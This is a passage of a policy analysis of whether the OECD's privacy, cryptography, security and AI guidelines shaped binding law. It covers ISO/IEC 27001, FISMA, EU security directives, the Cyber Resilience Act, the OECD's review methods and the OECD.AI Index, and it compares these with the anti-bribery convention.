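The contents page of ISO (2005), published in October, lists the annex as "informative", so auditors do not test anyone against it. The two missing principles protect people who are outside the organisation or have no power within it. The democracy principle states that security should be compatible with privacy and the free exchange of ideas. An employer that records every message its staff send could meet the standard if the law allows the recording, because the standard's privacy control requires no more than legislation and contracts do.

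The standard cites the OECD, but its main parts are older than the 2002 guidelines. It grew out of BS 7799, a British standard whose certifiable part dates from 1998. The cycle comes from quality management, and the draft's bibliography includes a 1986 book on the subject by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. At the Oslo forum, two years before ISO/IEC 27001 appeared, participants were already telling governments to make more use of the British standard and its international counterpart. The annex showed managers that a system they might adopt anyway also implemented most of the OECD guidelines, but ISO would very probably have published the standard without the guidelines.

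The standard's link to the OECD lasted one edition. BSI's *ISO27001 transition guide*, from the British standards body, explains that the 2013 revision had to follow a structure common to all ISO management standards. The revision dropped the annex on the OECD principles. It also dropped the explicit description of the cycle, and Ozkaya's *ISO/IEC 27001:2005 Information Technology* reports that not everyone welcomed that decision by the committee. The 2013 and 2022 editions each have a single annex, which lists security controls. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* describes the 2022 edition as still current in 2026. Some of the OECD's language survived without attribution in ISO/IEC 27000, the overview standard for the series. Its 2018 edition has nine "fundamental principles" that include awareness, responsibility, risk assessment and reassessment, but in place of ethics and democracy it mentions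 only societal values.

### What a certificate proves

An organisation that wants a certificate first decides which part of its work to cover. It assesses the risks to that part and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies the ones it has left out. After running the system for a while and auditing itself, it pays an outside certification body to examine it. A national accreditation body checks the certifier. ISO takes no part in this process and issues no certificates (ISO 2009).

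TÜV SÜD's *Certificate* (2025) shows how narrow certification can be. The German certifier issued it to DIN, Germany's national standards institute, which ran the secretariat of the committee behind the 2005 edition. It is valid for three years from August 2025 and covers DIN's digital platforms for managing standards. A customer who sees only the logo might assume that it covers everything DIN does. Even within the stated scope, a certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for managing security risks, but the organisation can still suffer a serious attack.

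ISO's annual survey recorded 7,732 certificates worldwide at the end of 2007 and 33,290 at the end of 2016, though ISO (2017) warns that the totals vary with how many certifiers reply. GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) gives a 2024 figure of 96,709, covering 179,877 sites. IAF (2024), then the international association of accreditation bodies, estimated that its database team detected 20,000 fake certificates a year across all management standards.

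Certification has probably grown mainly because a company without a certificate can lose contracts with customers who insist on one. No regulator punishes a company for failing to get certified. ISO has since applied the same model to managing AI.

### What governments said they had done

The OECD asked its members twice how they were carrying out the guidelines. By August 2003, 14 had replied, and most reported taking most of the actions they were asked about. Norway had based its national security strategy on the guidelines, and a Japanese official described Japan's strategy as consistent with them. But the OECD noted that many initiatives were high-level policy documents, and most of the practical ones were very new or still being planned.

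Eighteen countries contributed to the second survey, the OECD's *The Promotion of a Culture of Security for Information Systems and Networks* (2005). Almost all had finished a national strategy, and nearly all had, or were setting up, an emergency response team to deal with attacks and circulate warnings. The first such team, however, dated from 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. Two countries required businesses and citizens to adopt security controls before exchanging data with the government online.

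The OECD attributed this activity mainly to governments' wish to offer services online and their need to protect infrastructure such as power and water supplies. Neither reason depended on the guidelines. Almost all the countries had also changed their laws on computer crime, but many named the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime and EU legislation as their main models. Unlike the OECD principles, which contain no offences, the convention is a binding treaty with specific offences that a parliament can copy.

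These surveys are weak evidence of the guidelines' effect. Officials were reporting on their own governments, and the second questionnaire asked only for their most successful activities. Few countries had tried to measure whether their efforts worked. In the same year, the OECD nevertheless told an international meeting that the guidelines had had an impact at national, regional and global levels.

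The American government used the 2002 guidelines mainly for education. According to a news report on the mailing list Information Security News, the State Department said agencies would use them in outreach to companies, the public and other governments. The FTC promised tips on using broadband safely.

### American duties that came from elsewhere

Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) in November 2002, less than four months after the OECD adopted its guidelines, and the President signed it in December. The act requires every federal agency to assess its risks, train its staff, test its security at least once a year and prepare for incidents, so it covers at least four of the nine principles. The guidelines are very unlikely to have been the source, because a member of Congress introduced the bill in March 2002, before the OECD adopted them. The act also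 replaced an expiring one from 2000 that imposed similar duties.

FISMA also shows that a legal duty may achieve little without a penalty. Inspectors general review each agency every year and the White House can put pressure on its budget, but nobody can fine it. The Office of Personnel Management holds files on federal employees, and its auditors had criticised its security for years before it disclosed in 2015 that intruders had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people.

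The FTC issued security rules for financial companies in May 2002, the same week as the workshop where Swindle described the OECD draft. These rules also require risk assessments and safeguards that match the risks. They implemented a 1999 banking law, so the OECD text did not cause them either. American officials were working on similar ideas for the OECD and for their own regulations at the same time, which is enough to explain much of the resemblance.

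Breach notification laws began in California, after an intruder got into a state data centre in April 2002. The centre held the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, who did not learn of the breach for weeks. That September the governor signed a law that requires organisations to tell people when somebody has obtained certain unencrypted data about them. Other states followed, many of them after the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed in 2005 that it had sold personal records to criminals, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law. That year Uber agreed to pay the states $148 million for concealing a breach that affected 57 million people.

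The 2002 guidelines recommend sharing information about threats "as appropriate" but contain no duty to tell the victims. The OECD added breach notification to its privacy guidelines in 2013, after legislatures had already tried it. California's law had taken effect a decade earlier.

### European directives on essential services

The phrase "culture of security" reached European law. In February 2003 the EU's member states passed a resolution on "a European approach towards a culture of network and information security", and the 2004 regulation that created the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists developing such a culture as one of its purposes. The phrase was new and the OECD had just promoted it, which is good evidence that the EU borrowed it. But ENISA was an advisory body, and the regulation required nothing of companies.

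The Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive of 2016 imposed duties on companies. When the European Commission proposed it in 2013, it argued that a purely voluntary approach had not protected the EU sufficiently. The Commission had been concerned about critical networks at least since 2007, when attackers disabled the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. The directive promotes a "culture of risk management", which resembles the OECD's language, but it does not name the 2002 guidelines. The OECD had already withdrawn them when the EU adopted the directive.

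NIS left much to the member states, and they differed on which hospitals or energy companies counted as essential and set very different penalties. Its replacement, NIS2, covers more industries, requires maximum fines to be at least a set amount and makes company boards approve the security measures. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline for writing NIS2 into national law, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not reported doing so in full.

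NIS2 also provides the best case for indirect OECD influence. In October 2024 the Commission issued detailed rules under the directive for cloud companies, data centres and some other digital businesses, based partly on ISO/IEC 27001. A cloud company can therefore be fined for neglecting measures that began in a voluntary standard. But the rules draw on an edition from which ISO had already removed the OECD annex, and the risk management they take from it is older than the OECD text.

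| Law | Main duty | In application | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA, United States | Federal agencies assess risks and test their security | Since December 2002; Congress updated it in 2014 | No fines |
| State breach laws, United States | Organisations tell people whose data somebody has obtained | Since July 2003 in California and 2018 in all states | Varies by state |
| NIS Directive, EU | Essential services and some digital companies manage risks and report serious incidents | May 2018 to October 2024 | Each state chose |
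| NIS2, EU | The same for more industries, with a first warning within 24 hours | Since October 2024, where states have legislated | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential" entities; €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Manufacturers design secure products, fix flaws and report attacks | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

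### Security design, from a principle to a duty

The seventh principle of the OECD's 2002 guidelines was that participants should build security into information systems and networks. Security should be "a fundamental element of all products, services ...", according to the principle's explanation. The guidelines gave regulators no power to punish a manufacturer that ignored this advice by, for example, giving every home camera the password "admin".

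ISO/IEC 27001 would not necessarily have helped, because it matched the principle to an organisation's choice of controls for its own information. The manufacturer could have obtained a certificate for its offices and gone on selling the same camera. In 2016 criminals used a program called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices with default passwords. They then used the devices to attack an internet company, which made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for hours.

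California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020, and Britain banned universal default passwords in April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and will apply to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, except products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Before selling a camera in the EU, a manufacturer will have to assess the risks, remove known exploitable flaws and choose secure default settings. It will then have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Authorities will be able to impose fines and order unsafe products off the market. Manufacturers already have to report flaws within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them.

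The EU adopted the act in October 2024, 22 years after the OECD adopted its principle. The duty to design secure products will begin more than 25 years after the principle, so nobody can enforce that duty yet. In effect, the act adopts the view Rotenberg defended in Oslo. It places the burden on the manufacturer, who can remove a flaw from every camera at once, and gives the camera's owner no duties.

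The long delay makes it hard to credit the OECD with the result. When the Commission proposed the act, it cited recent attacks, including WannaCry, which spread through a flaw in Windows to some 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017. The idea of secure design was also older than the guidelines. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had published a well-known set of design principles in 1975, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The EU would almost certainly have passed the act without the OECD's principle.

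### The OECD replaces its own text

In December 2013 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to revise the 2002 guidelines, according to CSISAC's *OECD CDEP preparing review of the Security Guidelines* (2014), a notice from the civil society groups that advise the OECD. ITAC, which represents internet engineers at the OECD, published a criticism that the guidelines dealt with security only at its lowest level, that of data and machines, and neglected the economy and society that depend on them. On 17 September 2015 the OECD Council replaced the guidelines with a recommendation on digital security risk management.

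The new text treated security as an economic risk that an organisation's leaders should weigh against the benefits of going online. EPIC's *OECD Finalizes Risk Management Guidelines* (2015) quotes Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director responsible, as saying that "a totally secure digital environment is impossible". The text kept ethics and democracy, which ISO had left out. The Internet Society's *OECD’s New Approach For Digital Security Is A Major Milestone* (2015) welcomed the emphasis on human rights and respect for others' legitimate interests.

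The 2015 recommendation lasted until 26 September 2022, when the Council replaced it with a new one on risk management and adopted three more, on national strategies, the treatment of software flaws, and the security of products and services. The OECD (2022) also published a policy framework explaining how its security recommendations relate to one another. The recommendation on products encourages governments to make suppliers take more responsibility for security. The European Commission had proposed the Cyber Resilience Act eleven days earlier, so a proposal for a binding law on the same subject was already before the European Parliament. OECD studies of product security from 2021 could have reached the Commission's drafters before they made that proposal.

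## How the OECD checks whether its recommendations are followed

The OECD replaced its security guidelines after a review, and it reviews its other recommendations in much the same way. Governments report on themselves, a committee of the same governments approves a summary, and the Council takes note of it. These reviews have helped the OECD keep its texts up to date, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a particular country is doing what it agreed to.

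### A privacy review from start to finish

The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines* (2021) describes one review in detail. When the Council revised the privacy guidelines in July 2013, it instructed its committee on digital policy to monitor how members carried them out and to report within five years. The committee's working party settled on a method only in November 2018, four months after the report was due, and staff sent governments a questionnaire in 2019. Officials discussed a first draft that November and revised drafts in April and November 2020, and also sent written comments. The committee approved the report on 12 March 2021.

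Five days later the Secretary-General sent the report to the Council with draft conclusions. Under the draft, the Council would note the report, encourage countries to continue their efforts, and ask for another report in five years.

The officials who commented on the drafts represented the governments under review, and they had 16 months to object to anything in them. The OECD also consulted more than 60 experts from government, business, civil society and universities, led by Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's former privacy commissioner, and Gwendal Le Grand of the French CNIL. The reviewers therefore knew a great deal about enforcement, but the working party wanted to examine what governments were doing "with a view to identifying good practices", which gave the experts little reason to look for breaches.

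The procedure does not produce findings that a named country has failed to follow the guidelines. Citizens and companies can't start a review by complaining, and a government that ignores the result faces no penalty. The OECD can do more, since under its Anti-Bribery Convention examiners from other countries publish criticism of named states.

Twenty-eight of the OECD's 37 members at the time answered the questionnaire, as did three non-members, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand. The nine that did not answer included Ireland, whose regulator later fined Meta and TikTok. The OECD reported that all the respondents had passed privacy legislation and had set up an enforcement authority or were doing so. The United States was one of them, so laws for particular industries counted as privacy legislation even without a general privacy act. The finding also covers only whether laws and authorities exist,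 not how often the authorities act.

The next privacy report was due in 2026. In early December it was unclear whether the committee had finished it. These reports are for official use until the Council declassifies them, so a finished report can stay unpublished for some time.

| Text | Reviews | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 1980 | Begun in 2010; second report in 2021 | 28 members and three non-members in the second review | The Council revised the text in 2013; the 2021 report recommended more guidance but no revision |
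| Cryptography, 1997 | 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2024 | The OECD sent no questionnaire in the last review | No change |
| Security, 2002 | Surveys published in 2004 and 2005; review from 2013 | 14 countries, then 18 | The Council replaced the text in 2015 |
| AI, 2019 | Committee reports in 2021 and 2023; report to the Council in 2024 | 17 respondents on opportunities and seven on risks in 2024 | The Council revised the text in May 2024 |

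### Five cryptography reviews

The first four of the five-yearly cryptography reviews were on time, and the fifth was two years late. All five left the text unchanged.

The OECD's *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation concerning Guidelines* (2024) shows how little the latest review required of governments. Staff wrote a background report on developments since 1997, including quantum technologies and homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. The report also covered ways for the police to get around encryption, including key escrow and scanning messages on a user's device before they are encrypted. Delegates considered sending governments a questionnaire about whether the guidelines were still relevant, but decided they did not need one.

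Even that questionnaire would have covered the text rather than governments' conduct. By 2024 Britain's law on secret orders to companies was eight years old, but the procedure did not require anyone to ask how the government reconciled that law with the rule on publishing the conditions of lawful access.

In 2024, some delegations thought it was premature to say that quantum technologies had changed the relevance of the cryptography guidelines. But on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, The Record reported that month. The delegations may still have been right about the guidelines, because their principles do not depend on any particular algorithm. After the joint review of the security texts in 2027, cryptography will no longer have its own report.

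### What the OECD counted for AI

The OECD has much more data on AI policy. Twice a year it invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a database, with details such as the budget and the target group. The 1,020 initiatives and 41 national strategies in its 2024 report to ministers came from this database. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation and that "the wealth of policy initiatives" helped demonstrate their commitment.

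Counting initiatives does not measure compliance. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. Suppose one country funds ten programmes on trustworthy AI, but a tenant refused housing benefit by an AI system can't find out why. In another country, an old administrative law entitles a tenant in the same position to reasons and an appeal, but officials never think to enter the law in an AI database. The count would be ten for the first country and zero for the second, even though only the second gives the tenant what the principle describes.

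The count also gives very different measures the same weight. As evidence of progress on skills, the OECD listed an Australian scholarship programme for doctoral students and Korean school textbooks on AI ethics. Each would add as much to the total as a statute with fines. Because most of the principles concern how organisations build and run AI systems, a list of government programmes doesn't show whether those organisations follow them. The OECD collects reports from companies separately.

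Governments can also drop policies that the OECD has cited. The 2024 report gives President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of protecting workers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than nine months after ministers received the report. Every OECD member has had a national strategy since New Zealand published its own in July 2025, so counting strategies can't distinguish members that follow the principles from those that don't.

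In December 2023 the OECD also sent adherents' delegates a questionnaire about their difficulties and their views on advanced AI. Its chart of the main opportunities is based on 17 respondents, and its chart of the main risks on seven. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" regarded disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, but seven answers are too few to show what most of the 46 governments think.

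The answers about difficulties are more informative, because governments were admitting to problems. They said the main one was turning broad principles into practical measures, and they also mentioned a lack of technical knowledge and money. Several thought the principles would not be enough without regulation, and some asked the OECD to monitor progress and compare countries. The OECD has since produced a policy toolkit, which its page *AI Risk & Accountability* describes as practical guidance for turning the principles into action.

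### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD published the OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), which is meant to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have implemented the recommendation. It covers OECD members and five policy areas taken from the recommendation's advice to governments: research and development, the wider conditions for AI (such as data and computing power), governance, skills, and international co-operation.

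The OECD built the index from 28 indicators. It made the data from different countries comparable, estimated missing values, put all the indicators on a common scale, and combined them using weights. The choice of weights can change how countries rank. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on research and 0.3 on skills, while country B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A leads by 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights, but B leads by 0.57 to 0.50 if skills count double.

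The OECD calculated scores for 2023 and 2024 and tested how robust they were. The scores differed widely between countries and between parts of the index, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary from a Ukrainian state archive. The OECD plans to extend the index to all members of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that has merged with the OECD's AI work.

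For the advice to governments, the index improves on counting initiatives. The recommendation calls on governments to invest in research, so data on investment are reasonable evidence of whether they are following it. But a rich country with a large technology industry may score well for reasons unrelated to the OECD.

The index also omits the five principles on how AI systems should behave and who is responsible for them, including those on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD's project page, *AI Index*, originally described a measure that would be based on all ten parts of the recommendation and inform the 2024 review. The published index covers half of them and came out 21 months after that review. One likely reason for the narrower scope is that statistical offices already collect figures on research and skills, while there is no agreed measure of whether a country's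 AI systems are fair.

An outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, does grade countries on such questions. The first edition of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, rated and ranked 30 countries on 12 measures of whether their AI policies fit democratic values, and the 2022 edition covered 75. Marc Rotenberg, who had advised the OECD on cryptography in the 1990s, founded the group. It can criticise a government by name without asking that government to approve the draft, but it has no official standing, and its ratings reflect its own view of good policy.

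Published scores can influence governments by affecting their reputations. The OECD already ranks countries on digital government, and Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025* reports that governments celebrated good results. The average score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025. This doesn't show the ranking caused the improvement, because governments had other reasons to put services online and officials may learn to improve whatever the index measures.

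The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* is cautious about what the improvement means, concluding that progress is concentrated in strategies and frameworks "rather than in their consistent operational application". Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* identifies AI as one of the main areas where this gap is visible. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but only 30 have an institution responsible for governing it in the public sector. At least five therefore use AI in government without such an institution. This is much closer to a finding about compliance than a count of strategies is, and it would be even more useful if the countries were named.

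### The case for reviews without blame

The OECD's method has advantages. It is cheap, because governments supply most of the information and nobody has to investigate them. It also suits an organisation that adopts texts by mutual agreement, since a government that expected public criticism might refuse to accept the next recommendation or insist on even more qualifiers. Officials may also be franker about their difficulties when nobody will hold the answers against them. The governments that told the OECD they struggled to apply the AI principles might have said nothing if the admission had counted as a breach.

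Reviews can also spread good practice and start new work. In the 2021 privacy review, most respondents reported having reformed their laws in line with the 2013 revision, notably by adding duties to report data breaches. The OECD deserves only part of the credit, because the GDPR imposed that duty throughout the EU in 2018. The respondents also described work on government access to company data as urgent, and 21 months later OECD governments adopted their declaration on the subject. The review gave those governments an agreed starting point, although the European court's judgment against Privacy Shield in July 2020 had already given them another strong reason to act.

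These benefits mostly go to governments that already want to comply. A government that doesn't want to comply can fill in the questionnaire in an afternoon, or ignore it without consequence. The frankness also has a drawback for the public. The OECD's 2024 report attributes the difficulties to "some Adherents", so voters can't tell from it whether their own government is one of them.

The OECD can be more specific when it examines a single country. Its report on AI in Germany discusses the country's strengths and weaknesses and recommends policies. The report organises its findings by the six priorities of Germany's own AI strategy, which include research, the world of work and regulation. This is probably more useful to German ministers than a list of OECD principles would be, but it does not test whether Germany follows those principles.

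### Countries that want to join

The OECD has more leverage over countries that want to join. Its committees assess each candidate against the OECD's legal instruments and can ask it to change its laws and practices before they give the Council their opinion. The existing members must also agree to admit the candidate. The eight candidates in 2026 were Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand.

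Chile's record suggests that countries act faster on OECD standards before they join than afterward. In December 2009, a few months before it joined, Chile made companies criminally liable for bribery, as the Anti-Bribery Convention required. Its 1999 privacy law provided for no dedicated authority. The OECD Council did not recommend one until 2013, when Chile was already a member, and Chile passed a law creating a data protection agency only in 2024. This is a single case, and the bribery rules were binding while the privacy guidelines were not, so membership explains at most part of the difference.

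The prospect of membership may also have helped the AI principles to spread. All six non-members that accepted them in May 2019 wanted to join the OECD, and two, Colombia and Costa Rica, have since done so. Accepting a non-binding text was an easy way to show good will. But Egypt and Singapore accepted the principles without being candidates, so governments clearly had other reasons as well.

A committee can't get much from a candidate for membership if the recommendation requires little. Under the privacy guidelines, it can ask whether the country has a privacy law and an authority with the resources to enforce it, and it can recommend delay if not. Under the AI recommendation, a candidate with no AI law can reply that it has reviewed its rules and found them adequate. These reviews also put no pressure on the countries where most of the leading AI developers are based, because the United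 States has been a member since 1961 and China is not a candidate.

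## Why the three guidelines had different outcomes

Parliaments wrote the privacy guidelines into law but made little use of the cryptography and security guidelines. The OECD's reviews can't explain the difference, because the same committee looked after all three and none of its reviews put much pressure on governments. More likely explanations are the wording of the guidelines, who gained or lost by following them, and what other bodies did.

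### The outcomes side by side

| Test | Privacy, 1980 | Cryptography, 1997 | Security, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text cited? | Yes, in Australian and New Zealand statutes | Yes, in Australian policy | Yes, in the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Is it a legal duty? | Yes, in nearly every member country; in the United States only for some industries and states | Only for lawful access, which the guidelines permit but don't recommend | Yes, in EU law and parts of American law, with little sign that either came from the OECD |
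| Does someone have power to enforce it? | Yes, ranging from Canada's commissioner, who can only recommend, to EU regulators, who can fine | Yes, for lawful access in Britain and Australia | Yes, under EU directives and American state breach laws |
| Has that power been used? | Yes, though Australia took 37 years to impose a civil penalty | Yes, in Britain's notice to Apple | Yes, at least by American states, which obtained $148 million from Uber |
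| Years to the first duty derived from the OECD text | 8 (Australia, 1988) | None after 29 years | No clear case; the nearest is a set of EU rules from 2024, after 22 years, based partly on ISO/IEC 27001 |

Some European government may have used the privacy guidelines before Australia did, but it could have taken the same principles from Convention 108.

Privacy and security both have binding rules now, but the OECD text was a source only for some of the privacy rules. It helps to ask separately why a law exists and why it draws on the OECD text, because the same cause can make a law more likely and reduce the OECD's influence on it.

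There are at least seven plausible causes of the different outcomes, and three cases are too few to separate them. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. The cases also aren't fully independent, since Michael Kirby chaired the expert groups on both privacy and the first security guidelines. Comparing the cases can at most show which explanations fit them poorly.

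### Seven possible causes

The privacy guidelines called on members to legislate, while the cryptography guidelines only permitted laws on access. This difference explains why nobody has derived a duty from the cryptography guidelines, but almost by definition, since a parliament can't copy a duty that the text doesn't contain. The OECD's 1992 security guidelines fit this explanation less well, because they did call for legislation, yet many members later took a Council of Europe treaty as a main model for their computer crime laws.

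Existing statutes may also have helped the privacy guidelines. Nine members already had privacy laws in 1980, so the OECD's experts could draw on rules already in use. Security also had existing models, including a British standard and American rules for banks and federal agencies, but these seem to have reduced the OECD's influence, because legislators who already had a model didn't need another. Existing cryptography laws conflicted, with France restricting use and the United States restricting only exports.

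The third possible explanation is that countries lose trade if they don't legislate. Bygrave writes that even before the 1995 directive, the potential impact of European limits on data exports caused "much consternation", particularly in business. New Zealand and Japan later changed their rules partly to satisfy the EU. In cryptography the trade incentive worked against the American plan, because companies expected to lose customers if they adopted key escrow. The main evidence against this explanation is the United States, which exchanges a great deal of data with Europe and still has no general privacy statute. Australia's 1988 act is also evidence against it, since the act came seven years before the directive and had strong domestic causes.

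Privacy also had regulators with a professional interest in stronger rules. According to Bygrave, a small elite has usually shaped data protection law, and no mass movement for privacy compares with the environmental movement. In such a field, a few officials with permanent jobs can matter a great deal. Among officials, those in police and intelligence agencies had the strongest interest in cryptography policy. They wanted access to encrypted data, and Britain and Australia passed laws providing it. Japan counts against this explanation, because it passed its privacy law 13 years before it created a privacy commission. Privacy statutes also created most of the regulators, so regulators better explain how such laws grew than how they began.

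Outsiders can check whether some duties are met more easily than others. A customer who asks a company for her file will notice if it refuses. She can't see whether the company seriously assessed its security risks, or whether a minister has secretly ordered it to change its encryption. This difference fits the greater success of the privacy guidelines. But limits on how companies use personal data also became law in many countries, though customers rarely find out that a shop has sold their addresses. And auditors can check security management against ISO/IEC 27001, but that didn't turn the OECD's security principles into legal duties.

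Organised opposition explains the fate of key escrow well, and helps explain the missing American privacy statute. But the security principles met hardly any opposition, perhaps because they required so little, and nobody can confidently trace a law to them.

The last candidate explanation is a binding text from another body. Convention 108 and the 1995 directive obliged European governments to enact principles much like the OECD's, while no international body obliged governments to enact key escrow. EU directives also made security measures compulsory, but drew little from the OECD. Such a text therefore helps explain why a law exists, but often weakens the case that the OECD caused it. Neither Convention 108 nor the 1995 directive bound Australia when it passed its privacy law in 1988.

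### How a recommendation on bribery became a treaty

The OECD's work on foreign bribery is a useful test because it began with a recommendation and ended with a binding convention. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American companies complained that their European competitors could still pay bribes, and that those in Germany and France could deduct them from their taxes.

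In an invented example, an American and a French company compete for a contract worth $100 million before any bribe, and a bribe costs $10 million, paid in advance. If neither pays, each has an even chance of winning and can expect $50 million. If both pay, the chances are still even, but each can expect only $40 million. If only one pays, it wins and keeps $90 million, while the other gets nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by paying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither could. If only one government bans bribery, it puts its own exporters at a disadvantage, and other governments' promises to follow are worth little unless somebody checks that they are kept.

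The United States first tried for a binding agreement on foreign bribery at the United Nations. A working group finished a draft in 1978, but developing countries would not consider it without a code of conduct for multinational companies, which governments never agreed on. IELR's *OECD Delays Initiative on Foreign Bribery* (1994) reports that the American government demanded binding recommendations from the OECD at the end of 1993, and that the OECD put off the decision. In May 1994 the OECD adopted a non-binding recommendation, which a later report for the U.S. Congress attributes to American urging. American officials also used the press to embarrass European governments while French and German politicians were facing corruption scandals.

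In 1996 the OECD Council recommended that members stop allowing tax deductions for bribes. Fourteen members already disallowed them, and nine more, including France and Germany, had ended them by July 1999. In a revised recommendation in May 1997, the Council called a convention "an appropriate instrument" for rapidly making foreign bribery a crime, and set the end of that year as the deadline for opening it for signature.

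Negotiators from 33 countries completed the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) that November. Its preamble refers to the revised recommendation and states that bribery "distorts international competitive conditions". The treaty would come into force only when it had been ratified by five of the ten largest exporters that together accounted for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. This reassured each government that its companies would not be giving up bribery alone. The convention took effect in February 1999, less than five years after the first recommendation.

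The bribery case weakens two of the seven explanations. Only the United States had a comparable law in regular use, so a recommendation can succeed without many earlier laws. Bribery is also very hard for outsiders to detect, since both sides hide it, although examiners can easily check whether a parliament has made it a crime. Trade still helps explain the outcome, but in a different way. Countries without privacy laws risked losing data from Europe, whereas the United States was losing contracts because it had outlawed bribery, and it was powerful enough to press other countries to do the same.

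The reviews under the convention are much tougher than those of the three guidelines. Each country goes through several phases of evaluation and receives its own recommendations. If it still falls short, the group that monitors the convention can issue a press release or send a mission to the country, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. OECD training slides also list advising investors to take extra care. The National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (November 2025) reported that Spain had fully carried out 15 of its 70 recommendations, partly carried out 21 and not carried out 34. No such count is possible for the privacy guidelines, because the OECD has never given each country its own list of recommendations. In July 2026, reviewers praised Latvia's progress and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD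 group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*).

Foreign bribery is now a crime in all 46 countries that are parties to the convention, and more than 500 entities have been sanctioned, according to the OECD slides. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) nevertheless describes enforcement as "steady, but uneven". Concern about competitors led the United States to seek the treaty, and 28 years later a similar concern led it to enforce its own law less. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to concentrate on foreign bribery connected with international crime groups, according to the law-firm review *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). Five days later President Trump paused new cases, arguing that enforcement had gone too far and was making American companies less competitive. The Justice Department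 resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

### A complaint procedure, and a UN text that few governments used

The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, adopted in 1976, are voluntary recommendations to companies on subjects such as labour, human rights and the environment. Unusually, a binding decision of the OECD Council requires each adhering government to set up a "national contact point" to promote the guidelines. Since 2000, people affected by a company's conduct, or groups acting for them, have been able to complain to a contact point. It can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but can't order compensation or impose a fine.

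In 2009, for example, Britain's contact point concluded that the mining company Vedanta had failed to properly consult the Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people, about a planned bauxite mine in India. The procedure gave the Dongria Kondh's supporters an official finding against a named company, which no one could get under the privacy guidelines alone. But Vedanta disputed the finding, and the contact point imposed no penalty. The Indian government blocked the mine the following year under its own environmental and forest laws.

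Norway has since turned part of the multinational guidelines into law. Its Transparency Act of 2021 requires larger companies to look for and address human rights problems in their supply chains in accordance with the OECD guidelines, and its consumer authority can fine them. The OECD had added this process, known as due diligence, in 2011, ten years before the Act. The complaint procedure dates from 2000, but the guidelines had no such detailed process for a parliament to adopt until 2011. That supports the explanation based on wording, although Norway could have drawn the idea from similar principles that the United Nations endorsed in 2011.

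The UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data files are evidence that wording alone does not make guidelines effective. The UN General Assembly adopted them to encourage privacy laws in countries that had none, and to guide international organisations in handling data. They called for an independent supervisory authority and for penalties, 23 years before the OECD recommended specialised enforcement authorities. Bygrave finds that they went further than some other international texts in several respects, but had "little practical effect" compared with them.

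He bases that judgment partly on how often writers on data protection overlook the UN guidelines, at least in Scandinavia, so it doesn't measure their effect on laws. Still, nobody has pointed to a law that drew on the UN guidelines as the Australian and New Zealand acts drew on the OECD's. The UN text arrived ten years after the OECD's, when governments already had two well-known models. No large market restricted trade with countries that ignored it, and no group of examiners reported on those countries. Evidently, a demanding text with worldwide membership also needs other support, such as trade pressure or outside review.

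### Why governments choose soft law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses a scheme by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which an agreement is harder the more binding and precise it is, and the more authority it gives a third party to interpret or enforce it. The privacy and cryptography guidelines are both non-binding and have no court, but the privacy principles are more precise about what an organisation should do. The bribery convention is binding and defines an offence, though it leaves punishment to each country.

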